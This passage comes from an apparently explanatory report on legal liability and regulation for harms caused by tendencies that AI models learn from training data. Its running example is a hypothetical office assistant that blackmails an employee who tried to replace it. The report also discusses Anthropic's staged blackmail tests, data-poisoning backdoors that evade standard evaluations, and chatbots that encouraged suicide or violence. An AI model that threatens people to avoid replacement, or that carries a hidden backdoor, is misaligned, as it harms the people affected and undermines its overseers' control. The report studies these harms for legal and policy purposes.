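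Ramakrishnan doubts that abandoning the fault requirement would solve the problem. Evidence that a model causes harm would then be even more damaging to its developer, who could no longer respond by showing that they had been careful.

He suggests instead that legislatures penalise developers for failing to investigate. A developer that lost a lawsuit would pay extra damages unless it had discovered and disclosed the harmful incident or taken reasonable steps to do so. It could also pay extra if it had not employed competent, independent investigators to check periodically for risks of that kind. After a catastrophe, the directors and officers of a company without such investigators could be personally liable. Legislatures could impose similar penalties if the company had not used a precaution that a comparable developer used and that would plausibly have prevented the catastrophe.

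These penalties would work only if developers expected them to exceed what they saved by staying ignorant. They also depend on somebody winning a lawsuit first. If a court decided that the developer owed the employee no duty to prevent psychiatric harm, the developer would pay no penalty, however little it had investigated.

Ramakrishnan thinks changes to liability cannot fully correct developers' incentives. He concludes that the law must require developers to investigate and reduce their models' risks, and give independent parties the power to check that they do so before anyone is hurt. For pretraining data, those parties would need to see the corpus and the results of the developer's filter tests, which the leading companies have so far kept largely private.

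## Is a tendency learned from web text a product defect?

In a product liability case, the freight company's employee would have to prove that the assistant was defective, rather than that the people who built it were careless, as she would in a negligence case.

American law recognises three kinds of product defect. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, a product has a manufacturing defect if it was built incorrectly and a design defect if it was designed incorrectly. A kettle has a manufacturing defect if the factory left out a screw and the handle falls off, and a design defect if the plans put the handle directly above the steam. The third kind is a failure to warn buyers of a danger they would not otherwise know about.

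The employee would first have to persuade the court that the assistant is a product, a question American courts have not settled. Ramakrishnan cites a Missouri appeals court that treated a ride-hailing app as a product in 2025, and a California trial court that refused to treat social media platforms as products in 2023. The court might also not count her psychiatric illness, because these claims generally involve physical harm to a person or property, as the law blog Privacy World explains.

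### A bad batch or a bad recipe

Liability for manufacturing defects is the strictest of the three, because the company must pay even if it took all possible care. One practical reason is that an injured person can hardly be familiar with the manufacturing process and ordinarily cannot identify the cause of a defect, as a Californian judge observed in *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944). The employee knows even less about how the developer trained its model.

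Stanford Law School's post *The Foundry Problem* argues that a poisoned model has a manufacturing defect. If an attacker plants documents in the corpus to create a backdoor, the finished model differs from the one the developer intended to make. The developer cannot escape liability by saying that the attacker acted before the developer collected the text, since manufacturers are also liable for defective components they get from others.

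Ramakrishnan points out that lawyers generally understand a manufacturing defect as a flaw in a particular item, not a whole product line. Every customer using the same version of a model uses the same weights, so if one customer's assistant tends to threaten people, every customer's does. He thinks strict liability for such behaviour would be closer to liability for a defective design.

The number of faulty items can't be decisive, though. A drug company that contaminates one tank may ruin every bottle it fills that day, and all those bottles have a manufacturing defect because their contents don't match the formula. Ramakrishnan quotes a description of manufacturing defects that includes contaminated materials. The test is whether the product departs from a plan. A poisoned model arguably does, because its corpus contains documents the developer would have rejected. The same is true of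 a model whose developer meant to filter the whole corpus but skipped a tenth of it because of a software bug.

Ordinary web text is different because the developer collected it on purpose, the filters worked as planned, and training followed the intended recipe. Nobody wanted the model to threaten people, but an unwanted result is not necessarily a departure from the plan. If it always were, every dangerous product would have a manufacturing defect. A car that tips over on bends because its designers made it too narrow has a design defect, even though they wanted it to be stable.

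The employee might reply that her developer, like Anthropic, had published a document setting out the values its model should have. But such a document describes a goal without specifying how to build the model. Her claim is therefore for a design defect, unless someone tampered with the corpus or the developer failed to carry out its own plan.

### Choosing a safer design

For several decades, American manufacturers could be strictly liable for design defects too. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that this changed in 1998 with the *Restatement (Third)* on product liability, which recommended a "risk-utility" test that is closer to negligence. Under this test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative could have reduced the foreseeable risks of harm.

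The employee could propose a model with a different training corpus or stronger post-training. Some lawyers would object that a corpus is not a design. Ramakrishnan notes that pretraining is an automated search in which the weights are "discovered rather than designed". He accepts that a developer's standing instructions to a model can be part of its design, but thinks it is confusing to describe inadequate testing as part of the design. The law professor Catherine Sharkey argues that developers' choices, including how they clean training data, can support a product liability claim. Ramakrishnan agrees, but worries that jurors told to think about designs will misjudge the importance of such choices.

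His worry is justified for testing. A model tested for a year is the same product as an identical model tested for a day, so more testing is not an alternative design. But models trained on different text are different products, so choosing the text is part of the design, even though the developer doesn't design the tendencies the model learns from it.

A different corpus is still hard to defend as a reasonable alternative. Retraining a model on other text may change anything it does, whereas a carmaker can move a fuel tank without changing the brakes. The good examples that Tice and colleagues added slightly lowered scores on standard tests, and OpenAI found no clear benefit when models acted as agents. The employee's expert would have to say how this model would have behaved if trained on the other corpus, and the experiments do not support a confident answer.

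The evidence for post-training is better, since changes to safety training greatly reduced misconduct in Anthropic's tests. The employee's lawyers should therefore probably propose stronger post-training, even if they are sure that the tendency came from web text. The risk-utility test depends on whether a safer product was available, and the best way to reduce a danger may not be to remove its cause. The lawyers could also propose an assistant that holds back threatening messages until a person has read them.

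Under California's standard jury instructions, which Ramakrishnan quotes, jurors consider whether a safer design was feasible "at the time of manufacture". So a developer that finished its model in 2024 could argue that nobody had yet shown how to prevent blackmail by an office assistant.

The same instructions also help claimants by shifting the burden of proof. Once the employee proves that the design was a substantial factor in her injury, the developer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Under the *Restatement*, by contrast, she must prove that there was a reasonable alternative. This difference could decide a case about the corpus, because when the experiments conflict, the side with the burden of proof is likely to lose, and in California that would be the developer.

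The employee should be careful about combining claims. In *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), a California court held that a jury that had found a car's design not defective could not also find it negligent. If she lost her argument that the corpus was a defective design, her claim that the developer chose the corpus carelessly could also fail. A separate claim of inadequate testing would be more likely to survive.

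### What people expect of an office assistant

Some states also use a consumer-expectations test, under which a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Ramakrishnan calls this arguably the only genuinely strict test for design defects. Few buyers would expect email-answering software to blackmail their staff, and the employee would not have to propose another corpus or explain how the model learned to make threats.

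But the freight company is the consumer, and the employee is closer to a bystander. California extended strict product liability to bystanders in 1969, but they can still lose under a test based on what consumers expect. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), people injured by a bomb made from fertiliser sued the fertiliser's manufacturer. The court dismissed the claim because the victims could not show that the product was less safe than a farmer would expect.

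This should not defeat the employee's claim, because her employer did not expect or want the threat either. The test would be less useful to someone frightened by a debt-collection chatbot that the buyer chose because it was intimidating.

A developer might also argue that buyers have known since 2025 that models sometimes resort to blackmail. This argument is weak for a product advertised for office work, because people who read about a staged test may reasonably assume that the developer fixed the problem before selling the assistant. It is stronger for flattery, which many users now expect from chatbots. If consumers' actual expectations set the standard, a bad habit that every model has learned from the web could become acceptable because it is familiar.

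*Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* proposes relying more on consumer expectations. It argues that strict liability was originally about malfunctions that frustrate those expectations, and that "defect" should mean a failure in performance, not a flaw in the blueprint. This would suit inherited behaviour well, because a model has no blueprint in which anyone could find the tendency. The article also argues against a "perfection tax", which penalises a company's safety measures for being imperfect. This matters for language models, because a developer whose safety training prevents 99 threats out of 100 should not be worse off than one that did no safety training.

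### What to put in a warning

A warning claim looks attractive because warnings are so easy to give. The developer could have told the freight company that the model might act against staff who tried to replace it, and advised the company to have a person approve outgoing messages.

The developer would need to warn customers about how the model behaves, which it can learn only by testing. A list of what was in the corpus would be much less useful, because an office manager who learns that a model was trained on crime novels and essays about rogue AI would not know what to do about it.

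The employee would also have to show that a warning would have prevented the harm. Some courts presume that people heed warnings, but the freight company might have ignored this one, because following it would have required staff to spend time every day checking routine emails. A warning also does not excuse a developer that could reasonably have made the model safer, since the employee never had a chance to read the warning or refuse the assistant.

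### The lawsuit that blamed the corpus

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose app lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide less than a year after he began using the app. According to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders* by Tech Justice Law, which represents his parents, her suit was the first wrongful-death case against an AI chatbot company.

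According to Privacy World, she also claimed that the software was defective on a "Garbage In, Garbage Out" theory. She alleged that the company had trained its model on poor-quality datasets "widely known for toxic conversations" and sexually explicit material, and that these produced harmful replies, with results including sexual exploitation of children and encouragement of suicide. She separately claimed that the defendants knew about the toxic data and failed to warn users.

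In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of the case to continue. At that stage, the court had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, including that even user-created characters relied mainly on the app's programming and training data. If she had proved this, the company would have found it difficult to blame users for what the characters said.

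The court treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (2025) lists the design defects the court discussed. The characters imitated human mannerisms, and the app did not check users' ages, let them exclude indecent content or give them a way to report problems. The court accepted that users' conversations with the characters may have caused the harm, but reasoned that the conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

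That list does not include the corpus, and it is hard to say on which side of the court's line a corpus falls. Choosing training text is a decision about how to build a product, but Garcia objected to the text because it was sexual and abusive, which is an objection to its content. Courts are reluctant to hold anyone liable for content. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a court refused to hold the publisher of an encyclopedia liable for dangerous mistakes about mushrooms, partly because of the US First Amendment's protection of free speech.

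When the complaint is about what the model does, the corpus is probably best treated as part of the product's design. The employee objects that the developer used stories like the hobbyist's, about a ship's computer, to build something that sends email. She does not object to the story itself or want anyone to stop publishing it.

The ruling also affects companies that supply models to others. Garcia sued Google as the maker of a component, alleging that the app's model had originated at Google. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida said that Character Technologies' use of similar technology that Google had made public would not be enough to support the claim. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app and provided essential computing services, and the court let the claim proceed. The developer in the employee's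 case could face a similar claim because it supplied the model on which another firm built the assistant.

### Is a chatbot's reply speech?

The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment barred the whole case because users have a right to receive what the chatbots write. The court agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights, but it was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the model's output was speech. The defendants had compared their app to video games, which the Supreme Court protects. The court replied that games are protected because they communicate ideas through devices such as plot and dialogue, and that the defendants needed to explain how their app was similar.

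The two sides' supporters describe the ruling differently. Tech Justice Law writes that the judge found that chatbot output lacks the human intent needed for speech. This wording makes a provisional ruling sound more final than it was. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech organisation FIRE, criticises the court's analysis as cursory and notes that defendants have no automatic right to appeal such a decision immediately.

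Free speech is a smaller obstacle for the freight company's employee, because the First Amendment does not protect blackmail. But the developer could argue that it protects choosing text for a corpus. The Supreme Court has recognised that social media companies engage in expression when they select and arrange other people's posts. The comparison is weak, because those companies show the posts to an audience, whereas a developer compiles a corpus to train a model and hardly anybody reads it.

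### A settlement, and later complaints

The court never decided whether "garbage in" training data made the app defective. Ramakrishnan cites a January 2026 report that Character Technologies and Google had agreed to settle Garcia's case and four related ones. The May 2025 ruling therefore helps lawyers argue that a chatbot is a product, but gives them little guidance on what they must prove about its training data.

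A Texas complaint from December 2024, *A.F. v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2024), also mentions data. A character on the app had told a 17-year-old boy that killing his parents was a reasonable response to their limits on his time online. The complaint alleges that a much safer product was feasible at negligible extra cost, and attributes such replies to "design choices in data, training, and optimization". Blaming all three is sensible at the start of a case, when the claimants have not seen the developer's files. To win under the risk-utility test, they would eventually need to say which choice the company should have made differently.

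The suits against OpenAI that Ramakrishnan discusses focus more on later decisions. The complaint over Adam Raine's suicide alleges that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, moved up GPT-4o's launch to beat Google by one day and overruled staff who wanted more time for testing. Another complaint alleges that Microsoft approved the launch knowing OpenAI had cut the tests short. According to Anderson Kill, the Raine case, like Garcia's, treats the chatbot as a consumer product.

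This emphasis probably reflects what claimants can prove. A jury can easily understand an email in which an employee asks for another month of testing, but the corpus is secret and its effects are uncertain. The claimant would need an expensive experiment to show that training on different text would have produced a safer chatbot.

### The European test

If the freight company were in Rotterdam, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) would remove several of the employee's difficulties. It defines products to include software, and DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that the directive's preamble treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. A component can be intangible, so a developer can also be liable for a defective model that another company has built into an assistant.

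Her illness would count as well, because the Directive covers "medically recognised damage to psychological health". She could claim her lost wages, and national law would determine whether she could also claim for her suffering. The Directive does not cover distress that does not amount to a recognised illness.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. This test has two advantages over the American consumer-expectations test. "A person" need not be the buyer, so it matters less that the employee is a bystander. And people may be entitled to more safety than they have come to expect, so a developer could not defend a bad tendency merely by showing that all chatbots have it.

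The court must consider all the circumstances, including how the company presents the product, how people can be expected to use it and whether it continues to learn after sale. Offices often replace their software, so an assistant that manages email will foreseeably read about its own replacement. The employee doesn't have to propose a better corpus, but she can't win just by showing that the developer now sells a safer model, because under the Directive a better product does not by itself make an earlier one defective.

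The Directive also closes a gap that Ramakrishnan identifies in American law, where product liability generally applies only if someone has sold or distributed the product. If a developer's unreleased model threatened one of its own workers, an American product claim would fail. The Directive counts a company that develops a product for its own use as a manufacturer, and it also applies when a company first uses a product in its business.

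The Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that released a model purely for research could rely on this exception, but a company that gave one away to attract customers probably could not, since commercial supply can be free of charge. It is less clear whether the exception covers a non-profit developer that releases its weights but keeps its corpus secret. The Directive's articles do not define open-source software, and a court might decide that people who cannot see or change the training data have not received the complete software.

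A business that builds a paid assistant on an exempt model is still liable as the assistant's manufacturer. It would have to pay for damage caused by tendencies the model learned from a corpus the business did not choose, so it has good reason to test the model first.

### Which products the new rules cover

A 1985 directive still covers products that companies put on the market or into service by 8 December 2026. Its test of defectiveness is similar, but it does not mention software. An assistant first sold in Europe in November 2026 would therefore come under the old rules, even if it sent its threat in 2027. Developers replace their models so often that the old rules will matter less each year, but parties may dispute whether an updated assistant is a new product.

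The employee's claim could also stall if her country is slow to write the Directive into national law. Until it does, she generally cannot enforce the Directive against a private company, although judges should interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

### A flaw that nobody could have discovered

Article 11 contains the most important defence for developers. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is objective, so a developer cannot rely on its own staff's ignorance of the problem.

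The developer of the employee's assistant cannot defend itself by pointing out that nobody can reliably trace a threat to particular documents. It must show that the defect was undiscoverable, and the defect is the tendency to threaten people, whatever caused it. Anthropic's blackmail tests revealed that tendency in mid-2025, before researchers had good evidence about the influence of web text. A developer releasing an office assistant after 8 December 2026 could run the same kind of test.

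The 2026 findings therefore matter less than one might expect, because the defence had already become very weak for blackmail when the first tests appeared. Developers can still learn more from the findings about where misconduct comes from and how to reduce it.

The defence is stronger for behaviour that appears only in situations nobody has thought to test. The developer could argue that no laboratory can try every situation a model might meet. The employee could reply that each situation would have been easy to test, and that the defence is about the limits of science, not the size of a testing budget. Her reply is convincing when the situation is an ordinary part of the assistant's work, but much less so when the behaviour depends on a coincidence that no tester could have been expected to imagine.

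The defence may be strongest for planted backdoors. According to a Stanford Law School post, standard evaluations do not detect them because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Poisoning is the clearest example of a manufacturing defect, so an American developer could be liable for it despite taking every care. But in Europe, it may be the defect for which a developer most easily escapes liability.

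A developer that keeps control of its model has less room to use the defence. Under EU law, a product stays within the manufacturer's control while the manufacturer can still supply updates, and Article 11 refers to what was discoverable during that period as well as at release. The wording leaves some doubt about which date counts if knowledge improves after release. But the Directive elsewhere does not excuse a manufacturer for defects caused by a lack of safety updates that it could have supplied. It would be strange if a developer could learn that its hosted assistant blackmails people, leave it running, and still use the defence because the behaviour was not discoverable at release.

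Some countries may not allow the defence at all. Under Article 18, governments can keep existing laws that exclude it if they notify the European Commission by 9 December 2026. They can also exclude it later for specific categories of product if this is proportionate and serves the public interest. A government could try to exclude it for AI agents that act without human approval, arguing that the companies selling them are better able to bear the cost of unknown dangers than the people who receive the agents' emails.

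## Laws that govern training data directly

Negligence and product liability law apply once someone has been harmed, but other laws apply while a developer is still assembling its training data. These laws can require the developer to disclose its data, exclude some kinds of text, or meet a standard for how the finished model behaves. A behaviour standard would help the freight company's employee most, but lawmakers have mostly concentrated on disclosure and exclusion.

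| Rule | Who must comply | Disclosure of data | Limits on text | Control of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Providers of "high-risk" systems | None to the public | Errors and biases | Indirect |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Providers of general-purpose models | Public summary | Copyright opt-outs | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most advanced models | Report to the regulator | Filtering is optional | Yes, for large-scale risks |
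| China's 2023 measures and 2025 standard | Providers of generative AI services to the public | Records for inspection | Numerical limits | Yes, for the content of replies |
| California's AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI available to Californians | Public summary | None | None |
| California's SB 53 | The largest developers | None | None | Yes, for catastrophic risks |

### Data quality in the European Union

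Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers the data behind "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications. According to the European Commission's *Article 10*, which shows the text as amended in July 2026, the data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's intended purpose. Companies that develop AI and put it on the market, which the Act calls providers, must also look for biases likely to affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and take steps to correct them.

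Article 10 is mainly about whether data fairly represent the people on whom a company will use the system. It is aimed at problems such as a recruitment program that has learned mostly from men's careers. Its standard of accuracy also makes little sense for fiction, since a story about a blackmailing computer contains no error to correct. A lawyer could still argue that a corpus in which machines usually turn on their owners is biased in a way that endangers people's health, but the argument is not very convincing.

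The employee probably could not rely on Article 10 anyway. An assistant that only handles email is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, although one that also monitored staff performance might be. Even for a high-risk system, the duty falls on the system's provider, which may have bought its model from a developer and never seen the corpus. If developing a system involves no training, Article 10 covers only the data used to test it. A company that used someone else's model unchanged might claim this exception.

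Article 10 does not apply yet either. Most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that this law came into force on 27 July 2026. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into other products. The delay is meant to let companies see the necessary technical standards before they have to comply.

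### A public summary without the recipe

Article 53 reaches further because it applies to providers of general-purpose models, like the one behind the employee's assistant. Since August 2025, they have had to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that they must use its template, even if they release a model under an open licence. Providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market.

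Readers will learn little about the mixture from the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). For each type of data, the provider ticks one of three size ranges. The middle range for text is 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion would fall in the same range as a corpus 5,000 times smaller. The provider must name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3 per cent of the public data of that type.

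Providers that crawled the web themselves must list the top 10 per cent of domain names, ranked by how much content they took from each. Small companies can list fewer. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, reported that it was unclear whether providers should rank domains separately for text, images and other types of data or all together. Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, so a provider that relied on it could link to the archive and explain in general terms how it chose which parts to use, without listing any websites.

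The Commission does not require providers to disclose their exact mix of sources in the summary, and it treats the way they curate their data as commercially sensitive. A provider might mention fiction among its types of content, but it need not disclose how much it used or how often it repeated that fiction in training. If it had added a million documents about well-behaved AI, the summary would show that it had used synthetic data and which model had written it, but not what the documents were about.

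In one section, the provider describes in general terms how it removes illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material and terrorist propaganda. The Commission excludes "data selection practices" from this section, giving the example of choosing data to make a model more capable. Stories about scheming machines are legal, so a provider would not have to say here whether it had looked for them.

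The template is designed mainly to help people enforce existing rights, especially copyright and privacy rights. The Commission also hopes that researchers will use the summaries to study "potential risks and harms associated with the data used". Researchers will struggle with this without the proportions, since the documents that changed the behaviour of the Tice team's models made up only about 1 per cent of the training data.

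Compliance was poor at first. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that an exhaustive search found only five summaries published by 12 January 2026. None of the major providers had published one, although many had released updated models. The Commission could not yet fine them.

Article 53 also requires documents that the public does not see. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, providers must keep technical documentation for regulators and give companies that build on a model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. Annex XI to the Act requires the regulators' version to explain how the provider obtained, selected and cleaned its data. The version for other companies would be a suitable place to warn the firm that built the employee's assistant that the model had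 resorted to blackmail in tests. Providers of open models are exempt from both duties unless the model poses "systemic risk".

### Stricter rules for the most advanced models

Systemic risk means a large-scale danger specific to the most capable models. The definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* includes serious harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Providers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, "including their sources" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 55*). A training corpus could be one of those sources, so this article comes closest to addressing behaviour that models learn from their data.

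Under the Act, a model presumably belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of weights by the number of tokens and then by six. For a model with 100 billion weights trained on 20 trillion tokens, this gives

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²⁵,

which is just over the threshold. The models in Tice's main experiment took about 2.3 × 10²², more than 400 times less than the threshold. A statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu by people who drafted guidance on these duties assumes that only about 5 to 15 providers will have to follow them.

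That guidance is the safety chapter of the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The chapter asks companies that sign the code to test a model's "propensities" as well as its capabilities, using open-ended tests that might reveal unexpected behaviour. Signatories must also gather background information about each risk, and one suggested method is to review training data, for example for signs of poisoning.

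A signatory to the Code must reduce any unacceptable risk before going ahead. The Code's first example of how to do this is filtering training data that "might result in undesirable model propensities". No other rule discussed here refers so directly to tendencies that a model learns from its data.

Even so, filtering is only one of eight examples, and a signatory can choose others. The Code's example of data to filter out is written reasoning that does not reflect how a model actually reached its answer. This is useful for a specialised kind of training data but gives a developer little idea what to look for in trillions of words of web text.

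It is sensible to leave the choice to developers because some filters make models worse. The Code partly offsets this freedom by requiring detailed reports. Before releasing a model, a signatory must send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a report describing the training data, the relevant test results, and each safety measure and its limitations. If a developer had never considered how its corpus affected the model's conduct, it would have little to report on the subject, and the AI Office could ask it to explain the omission.

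Signatories must also let independent evaluators study the version of a released model that has the fewest safety measures, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. This could expose tendencies learned in pretraining that later training usually hides. But the Code does not guarantee evaluators access to the corpus, so they may find that a model makes threats without being able to investigate why.

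A tendency to send threatening emails might be a systemic risk if assistants in 100,000 offices share it, though a single such email is not. This is especially so if the assistants resist replacement, because loss of human control is one of the risks that every signatory must assess.

### What the Commission can enforce

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, told Jahangir in an interview that the AI Office can now demand information about companies' safety practices and ultimately fine them. The office sent its first requests about three weeks after 2 August. Uuk cited a report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were among the recipients.

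The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The AI Office can also request corrective measures, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the July amendments expanded its enforcement role.

The AI Office can fine a provider that leaves out the summary of its training data or fills in the template incorrectly. It cannot use Article 53 to fine a provider whose training data made its model dangerous if the provider summarised that data accurately. To fine that provider, it would have to show that the provider had failed to deal with a systemic risk under Article 55.

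### Numerical limits in China

China's rules are more specific about what companies must keep out of a corpus. The main regulation is the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in 2023. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* explains that draft technical requirements added practical detail to the Measures. According to SESEC, a 2024 version set a clear standard for the security assessment the Measures require.

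A national standard with detailed tests followed in November 2025. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) sets limits at several stages.

| Stage | Check | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after collecting from a source | Random sample | No more than 5% "illegal and unhealthy" content |
| After filtering, by hand | At least 4,000 items of each type of data | At least 96% acceptable |
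| After filtering, by software | At least 10% of each type of data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Finished model, general questions | At least 1,000 questions, checked both by hand and by software | At least 90% of replies acceptable |
| Finished model, refusals | At least 300 questions it should refuse and 300 it should answer | Refuses at least 95% of the first group and at most 5% of the second |

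A source can be a website, a data supplier or a ready-made dataset. If a sample of 1,000 pages from a website contains 60 unacceptable ones, the company must reject the whole site. If it contains 40, the company may use the site but must filter it.

The manual check can be reliable even though 4,000 items are a minute part of a large corpus. Suppose that 3.5 per cent of the text is still unacceptable after filtering. The sample would contain 140 bad items on average, and the usual variation due to chance would be about

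√(4,000 × 0.035 × 0.965) ≈ 12.

The corpus passes if the sample has no more than 160 unacceptable items, which would happen about 96 per cent of the time. If 4.5 per cent of the text were unacceptable, the sample would contain 180 such items on average, and the corpus would pass only about 7 per cent of the time. The check distinguishes fairly well between corpora on either side of the limit, provided that the sample is random and the readers judge it correctly.

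A sample of 4,000 documents is almost useless for finding rare text. If an attacker had planted 250 documents among 3.15 billion, the chance that the sample would include any of them would be about 1 in 3,000. The software check would cover about 25 of the planted documents, but the software would have to recognise them. The standard separately requires companies to inspect their models regularly for backdoors.

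### What counts as harmful

"Illegal and unhealthy" content covers 29 categories. Eight concern what the standard calls socialist core values, and they include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, and promoting violence or pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination. The rest include copyright infringement, unfair competition, defamation, invasion of privacy and endangering someone's physical or mental health.

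The limits depend on whether a text is objectionable in itself, not on what a model might learn from it. A website full of stories about computers that blackmail their captains would probably pass, because the stories describe a crime without promoting it and don't endanger readers. A site would fail if 6 per cent of its essays harmed the national image.

The tests of the finished model are more relevant to its conduct. They cover the same 29 categories, plus two for inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as counselling. A threat to publish someone's private correspondence could count as endangering that person's mental health. But the testers judge the model's replies to questions, whereas the freight company's assistant made its threat while managing an inbox. A pass rate of 90 per cent is also better at catching common faults than rare ones, since a model could give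 100 unacceptable replies to 1,000 questions and still pass.

The standard covers services offered to the public, so it might not apply to an assistant that a company uses only internally. The translation's editors at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology also question how far China can enforce the stricter measures while its AI companies are competing fiercely.

### Disclosure in California

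California's AB 2013 is closer to Article 53 than to the Chinese standard. According to a court quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), developers of generative AI available to Californians must post a high-level summary of their training datasets covering twelve topics. Most of these concern where the data came from, whether it includes copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected it.

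The developer must also state whether it cleaned or modified the data and why, which is more useful for understanding a model's behaviour than the other topics. A developer that removed stories about rogue AI to make its model safer should therefore say so. But one that never considered such stories can truthfully write that it removed spam and duplicates, and the law requires nothing more.

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, had already sued to stop the state from enforcing it. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* reports that xAI invoked the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments. According to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), xAI argues that information about the data it obtained from others is a trade secret. CAIDP, which supports the law, says OpenAI and Anthropic were already working to comply.

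In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that he ruled only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, not that the law was constitutional. xAI appealed, and in July CAIDP expected a decision later that year.

California's defence of its data disclosure law matters for any future law about what models learn from their data, because American courts generally give governments more freedom to make businesses disclose plain facts than to make them express opinions. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) quotes the state's attorney general, who described the summary the law requires as "important factual information" that helps consumers choose between models. A law that required a developer to say its corpus encourages threats would compel a disputed scientific judgement, so it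 would be easier to challenge than one that required the developer to report that its model made threats in 3 of 1,000 test runs.

### Laws on catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, addresses model behaviour more directly. It requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers extortion by a model only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach.

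Neither law specifies what a corpus must contain or requires developers to study its effects. A developer might examine its training data as part of its published plan, or rely entirely on later training and tests.

The federal government has tried to limit such state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state regulation of AI. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order could not itself invalidate a state law, which would take a court ruling or an act of Congress.

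### When breaking a rule is evidence of carelessness

These laws could also help the employee prove negligence. American courts often treat a breach of a safety statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024). The legislature would already have decided what a reasonable developer would have done, so she would not have to argue about it.

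The statute must be meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. In the English case *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), a shipowner carried sheep without the pens required by rules against animal disease, and a storm washed the sheep overboard. Pens would have saved them, but their owner lost his case because the rules were meant to prevent infection, not drowning.

The employee would have the same difficulty with most laws on training data. Even if the developer had ignored AB 2013, that law is meant to inform the public about data, not to protect office workers from threats. She would also have trouble showing causation, because publishing an accurate summary would not have changed the model. SB 53 is about dangerous behaviour, but its purpose is to prevent catastrophes.

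Article 55 would be more useful to an employee in Rotterdam. If the developer had skipped tests that the Act requires, it would have broken a rule meant to protect people's health and safety, and the tests might have revealed the blackmail. The developer could reply that the rule covers risks to society, not to one employee. Under the Product Liability Directive, the breach might also support a presumption that the product was defective.

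A breach that does not count as negligence in itself can still be persuasive evidence of negligence. Suppose a developer promised in its published safety plan to test every model for blackmail before release, and its files show that it did not. A jury could reasonably conclude that the developer knew the precaution was worth taking.

According to van der Merwe and his co-authors, courts usually treat compliance as necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability, unless the legislature has decided otherwise. A developer whose corpus passed China's 96 per cent test could show that it had taken care to remove pornography and libel, but that would do little to answer a complaint that it never checked whether its model threatened people.

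### Should developers have to find out what a corpus teaches?

None of these laws expressly requires developers to investigate which tendencies their models learn from training data. A legislature could create such a duty, for example by requiring large developers to search their data for text plausibly linked to serious misconduct, train small models with and without that text, and report the results to a regulator along with tests of the finished model.

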